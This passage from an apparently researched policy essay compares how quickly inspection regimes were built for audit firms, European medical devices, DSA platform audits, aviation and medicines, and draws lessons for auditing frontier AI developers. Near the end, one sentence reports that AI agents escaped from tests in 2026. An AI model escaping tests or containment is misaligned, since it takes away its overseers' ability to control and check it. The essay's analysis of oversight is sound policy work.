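| Medicines (US) | About a year (1906 to 1907) | About 31 years for safety, 55 for effectiveness | Reviewing the evidence on every new drug before it goes on sale |

### Company audit in the United States

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after accounting scandals at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Before then, the firms had mostly reviewed one another. Brundage and colleagues propose a supervisor of AI auditors modeled on the PCAOB.

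The Board held its first public meeting in January 2003. Its acting chief called inspecting the four largest accounting firms a "Herculean task", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Four Top Accounting Watchdog's List*. The article put the Board's first-year budget at $36.6 million. That is more than three times what the US AI institute gets now, even before adjusting for inflation.

Inspectors nevertheless began with those four firms in June 2003 and finished in December. The firms had consented to these "limited inspections", according to the PCAOB's *Board Releases Reports on 2003 Limited Inspections of Big Four Accounting Firms*. Their consent mattered because the Board's authority over a firm comes from registration, and American firms did not have to register until 22 October 2003, according to the PCAOB's *The First 500 Days*.

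The inspectors looked at about 16 audits at each firm. They also examined how the firms paid and promoted their partners and checked their own work. Although the sample was small, the Board's chairman, William McDonough, told Congress that it had revealed "significant audit and accounting issues" (Accounting Today's *PCAOB Found "Significant Audit and Accounting Issues" in Big Four Inspections*). For 2004 the Board planned to inspect eight firms fully and look at roughly 500 audits (Accounting Today, 2004). That is about 60 per firm, nearly four times as many as the year before.

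The Board therefore covered the largest firms within 18 months of its first inspection, but the smaller ones took longer. The law requires yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and inspections at least every three years for the rest. In 2004 the Board inspected the eight largest firms and 91 smaller ones, out of roughly 900 subject to inspection, according to the trade magazine Compliance Week. The three-year cycle required about 300 small-firm inspections a year. To catch up, the Board needed to inspect about 400 small firms in each of the next two years, so it is unlikely to have covered every firm before the end of 2006.

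The PCAOB was also slow to report its results, publishing its findings on the four largest firms in August 2004, eight months after the inspections ended. In 2005 Compliance Week counted only nine reports from the 2004 inspections, none of them on a large firm. The magazine also reported that the PCAOB expected to have 450 staff by the end of 2005. The PCAOB planned to assign about half its staff to inspections once it had finished hiring, which would mean roughly 225 people.

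The Board could hire this quickly because the profession it was inspecting already existed. Two former partners from the big audit firms helped design the inspections, and the Board then looked for inspectors "who had walked in the shoes of an auditor", as one person quoted by the SEC Historical Society put it. The country had thousands of experienced auditors to recruit from, whereas the only experienced frontier AI auditors are the few dozen people at places like METR.

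### Medical devices in Europe

The EU has no central agency that approves medical devices. Manufacturers of all but the simplest devices pay a "notified body", an inspection organisation approved by a national authority, to certify their products. Confidence in this system fell after the discovery in 2010 that the French company PIP had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A German notified body had certified the company's quality system. In 2017 the EU adopted a stricter regulation, and every notified body that wanted to keep certifying devices had to qualify again.

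| Date | Notified bodies approved under the 2017 regulation | Next deadline |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 9 | New rules to apply from May 2020 |
| April 2021 | 20 | New rules to apply from May 2021 |
| June 2022 | 30 | Old certificates to expire by May 2024 |
| January 2023 | 36 | Old certificates to expire by May 2024 |
| November 2024 | 51, including those approved only for diagnostic tests | Old certificates to expire in 2027 or 2028 |

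Approval was slow even for experienced organisations. They could apply from November 2017, and the first was approved 14 months later, in January 2019. *EC Discusses Notified Body Designation Progress* (Brennan, 2020) reports that a year after that, 40 of the 49 existing bodies had applied but only nine had been approved. *No Quick Fix When It Comes To EU Medtech Notified Body Designations*, from the industry news service Citeline, describes a 15-step process. There is no official average for how long the process took.

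The EU postponed the start of the new rules by a year because of the Covid pandemic. The extra year helped, and Mezher (2021), in *MDR/IVDR*, reported the twentieth approval a few weeks before the new start date. The European Commission's *State of play on the implementation of the Medical Device Regulations* (2022) described 30 approvals by June 2022 as part of "considerable progress".

But the number of approved bodies was a poor measure of capacity. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new rules, and the notified bodies had issued only 1,990 certificates. The Commission expected them to have issued about 7,000 by May 2024, when the 22,793 certificates issued under the old rules would expire, according to the legal news site JD Supra. Hospitals therefore risked losing devices that nobody had found to be unsafe.

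In January 2023 the European Commission therefore proposed moving the deadline again, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The resulting law, which EU Monitor reproduces, explains that the capacity of the notified bodies was "still not sufficient" and that many manufacturers, especially small ones, were not ready to show that they complied. It moved the deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

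Even those dates were ambitious. The notified bodies went from 1,990 certificates to 7,000 in 19 months, or about 260 a month. At that rate, replacing the remaining 15,800 would take another five years, until the middle of 2029. The workload may be smaller, because some manufacturers will withdraw old products instead of certifying them again.

Progress continued after that. Gesundheit Österreich (2025), Austria's public health institute, surveyed 51 bodies approved for devices, diagnostic tests or both as of November 2024. But AgencyIQ's *The devil is in the details* found that, seven years after the regulation came into force, there were still fewer notified bodies than under the old rules. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that in 2026 the Commission was still changing how these bodies work and that a wider revision was on the way.

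The EU started with 49 working inspection organisations and thousands of trained staff, but still created a shortage by making all of them requalify at once while inspections became more demanding. An accreditation scheme for AI auditors could cause a similar shortage, since it would start with far fewer organisations. It would be safer to let existing evaluators work under provisional approval while the scheme assesses them, and to make audits compulsory only once enough have passed.

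### Online platforms in Europe

The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online services, came into force in November 2022. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and their audits were due by the end of August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*.

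The auditors had little time to prepare because the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 20.10.2023* (2023) set out the detailed rules after the first audit period had begun. During the consultation, auditors had warned the Commission that the timetable was difficult and that they had no benchmarks for judging compliance. The Commission still required "reasonable" assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence that the audit has missed nothing important.

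All 19 services published an audit in November or December 2024. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* counts almost 3,000 pages of reports, covering up to 178 obligations. Three of the big accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits. If capacity just means having enough auditors to produce a report on every service, the EU had it from the first year.

Opinions differed on the quality of the reports. A Commission official called the first round largely a success, said that auditors had looked "diligently" at the platforms' inner workings, and noted that many companies were already correcting problems (Bertuzzi, 2024, *Facebook, TikTok, YouTube were diligently audited under EU digital rulebook, official says*).

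Researchers who read the reports were much less impressed. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's obligations because the Commission was investigating the company. EY argued that the Commission might have evidence the auditors had not seen. These were some of the obligations where an outside opinion would have been most useful.

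EY had also agreed with Meta, which owns Facebook, not to give opinions on how to interpret the law. EY often copied the law's wording as its standard and used Meta's definitions of vague terms, so Facebook itself decided that handling a complaint "without undue delay" meant within 72 hours. Under the law, auditors are expected to be able to audit algorithms, but EY, KPMG and Deloitte all declined to give an opinion on how the platforms' algorithms were designed or operated.

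*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. One rule bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Facebook's auditors accepted the ages users had typed in. YouTube's auditors reported checking that the company sorted adults from minors with reasonable accuracy, but gave no method or error rate. Both platforms got positive conclusions. On another rule, about letting users change what the platform recommends, TikTok's auditor admitted that it could not get enough evidence for the whole period and reached a negative conclusion, so its candour seems to have counted against TikTok.

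Solarova and colleagues saw only the public versions of the audits, so the confidential annexes may contain better tests. If they do, the audits are more useful to the Commission than they look, but no more useful to anyone else.

X, formerly Twitter, had a tougher auditor in FTI Consulting, which assessed the obligations under investigation and was the only firm in the first round to find that a platform had failed to properly assess and reduce the risks from its service. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on those risks, then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the obligations the Commission was investigating. Changing auditors is legal, and some audit laws require it to protect independence. But a company that can replace a critical auditor with a more cautious one has considerable control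 over what its audits find. AI developers have similar control because they can also choose their evaluators.

Reported results improved in the second round of audits, when the share of obligations with a negative conclusion fell from 11% to 6%, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). More than four-fifths of services still failed overall, which suggests that auditors were not just approving whatever their clients did. KPMG, which does some of these audits, also found that auditors described their testing methods inconsistently. The number of Commission investigations led auditors to give X a negative overall opinion, but to give Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion.

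By 1 December 2026, most of the large platforms had begun publishing their third round of reports under the Digital Services Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the auditor FTI rated the pornography site Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to check every visitor's age. Even repeated, correct audit findings can change nothing unless the regulator acts on them.

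### Aviation, medicines and the part played by disasters

American regulators began inspecting aircraft and medicines quickly, but the first inspections were narrow. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926, partly because the industry thought passengers would not trust unregulated aircraft, and the Commerce Department certified its first aircraft design in March 1927. Responsibility for safety then moved between several bodies. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and two years later Congress gave responsibility for safety to an independent agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration.

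Under the 1906 law on medicines, government chemists could act against mislabelled drugs that were already on sale. Manufacturers did not have to show that a new drug was safe until a 1938 law, passed the year after a company sold an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. They did not have to show that a new drug worked until 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the US. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. She could do this because the 1938 law let the agency hold up a drug while it waited.

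In all of these cases except online platforms, a disaster or scandal led to a new or stronger law, which suggests that governments tend to fix weak inspection only after people have been hurt. But a disaster produces political support and money much faster than it produces inspectors. Congress created the PCAOB within a year of Enron's collapse, but the board still had a backlog in 2005. The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 have led to formal questions from the EU's AI Office, but not yet to a general requirement that developers undergo audits.

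Inspection can also get worse after it has become adequate. The US Federal Aviation Administration had more than half a century of experience when it left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes then crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

### Why AI could take longer

The PCAOB's inspectors could judge an audit against standards that accountants had used for decades. The DSA's auditors had a new law full of undefined terms, and many let the platforms define them. AI auditors are closer to the position of the DSA's auditors, since they would often check a developer against its own safety policy. Without better standards, audits of AI companies could begin quickly and remain shallow for years, as the platform audits have.

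AI systems also change faster than most things that inspectors examine. A company's accounts for 2025 will be the same next month, and a manufacturer cannot redesign an implant once it is inside a patient. Recommendation algorithms keep learning from new data, which is why TikTok's auditor could not vouch for the whole year. Frontier models also change constantly, so an annual audit would suit only the parts that change slowly, such as the rules on who may approve a release.

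The third problem is a shortage of experts, and the device regulation shows that it can last even when an industry starts with a trained workforce.

### Why AI could be quicker

Perhaps ten developers make frontier models, so there are few companies to inspect. By comparison, the PCAOB had about 900 audit firms to oversee, and Europe's notified bodies had almost 23,000 certificates to replace. Auditing all ten developers every year would take about 32 person-years, equal to a seventh of the inspection staff that the PCAOB was planning for 2005. The platform audits, which have a similarly short list to cover, covered all of it in their first year.

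Automated testing would save some time. Solarova and colleagues want auditors of platforms to create simulated users, have them scroll and click, and record what the algorithm shows them. These tests could run all year instead of on one day. AI institutes already automate many of their tests, whereas a PCAOB inspector reading an audit file in 2003 had no similar tools.

Existing firms could also help. Accounting firms know how to handle confidential records and trace a claim to its evidence, and security firms know how to attack a computer system. When such firms audited the platforms, they produced reports on time but used methods from financial auditing, in which a control that works today will probably work tomorrow. Pairing them with AI evaluators would be better than using either alone, and the DSA's rules already allow several organisations to share an audit.

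### How much can these comparisons tell us?

Solarova and colleagues argue that conventional auditing is structurally unsuited to AI systems, because it checks whether documented controls exist at one moment, while the behaviour that matters emerges from a changing system and the people using it. If they are right, better training or more staff would not fix the problem. The time it took to build a corps of financial inspectors would also be a poor guide to the time needed for AI, because much of the work would be inventing the methods.

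Brundage and colleagues are more optimistic. They call the difficulties "substantial but not unprecedented" and point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. The two views are compatible, because experience in other industries is good evidence that a company can survive opening its files to outsiders, but weak evidence that the outsiders will know what to look for in files about an AI system.

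Five cases are too few for an average interval, and the second interval depends heavily on the test of adequacy. The platform audits were adequate almost at once if judged by the number of reports, but are still inadequate if judged by whether they examined the algorithms. The cases also include only industries where a government eventually passed a law and paid for inspection. Adding industries where this never happened would make the record look worse.

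The starting point for AI is also unclear. Most developers have no legal duty to allow outside audits, so in most countries the first interval has not begun. Yet METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025 with the company's consent, much as the PCAOB inspected the four largest firms before they had to register. Those early inspections gave the Board a head start because compulsory ones followed within months, but it is not certain that compulsory AI audits will follow METR's review.

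The first audit of ChatGPT under the DSA will be a closer comparison. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under the DSA's strictest rules (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), making it one of 28 services in the top tier, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, and the audit is due within a year of that. The auditor will have to judge how OpenAI assesses ChatGPT's effects on children, mental health, elections and public security, and decide whether to give an opinion on the algorithm. It will not have to check whether OpenAI protects its model weights or keeps its promises about dangerous capabilities.
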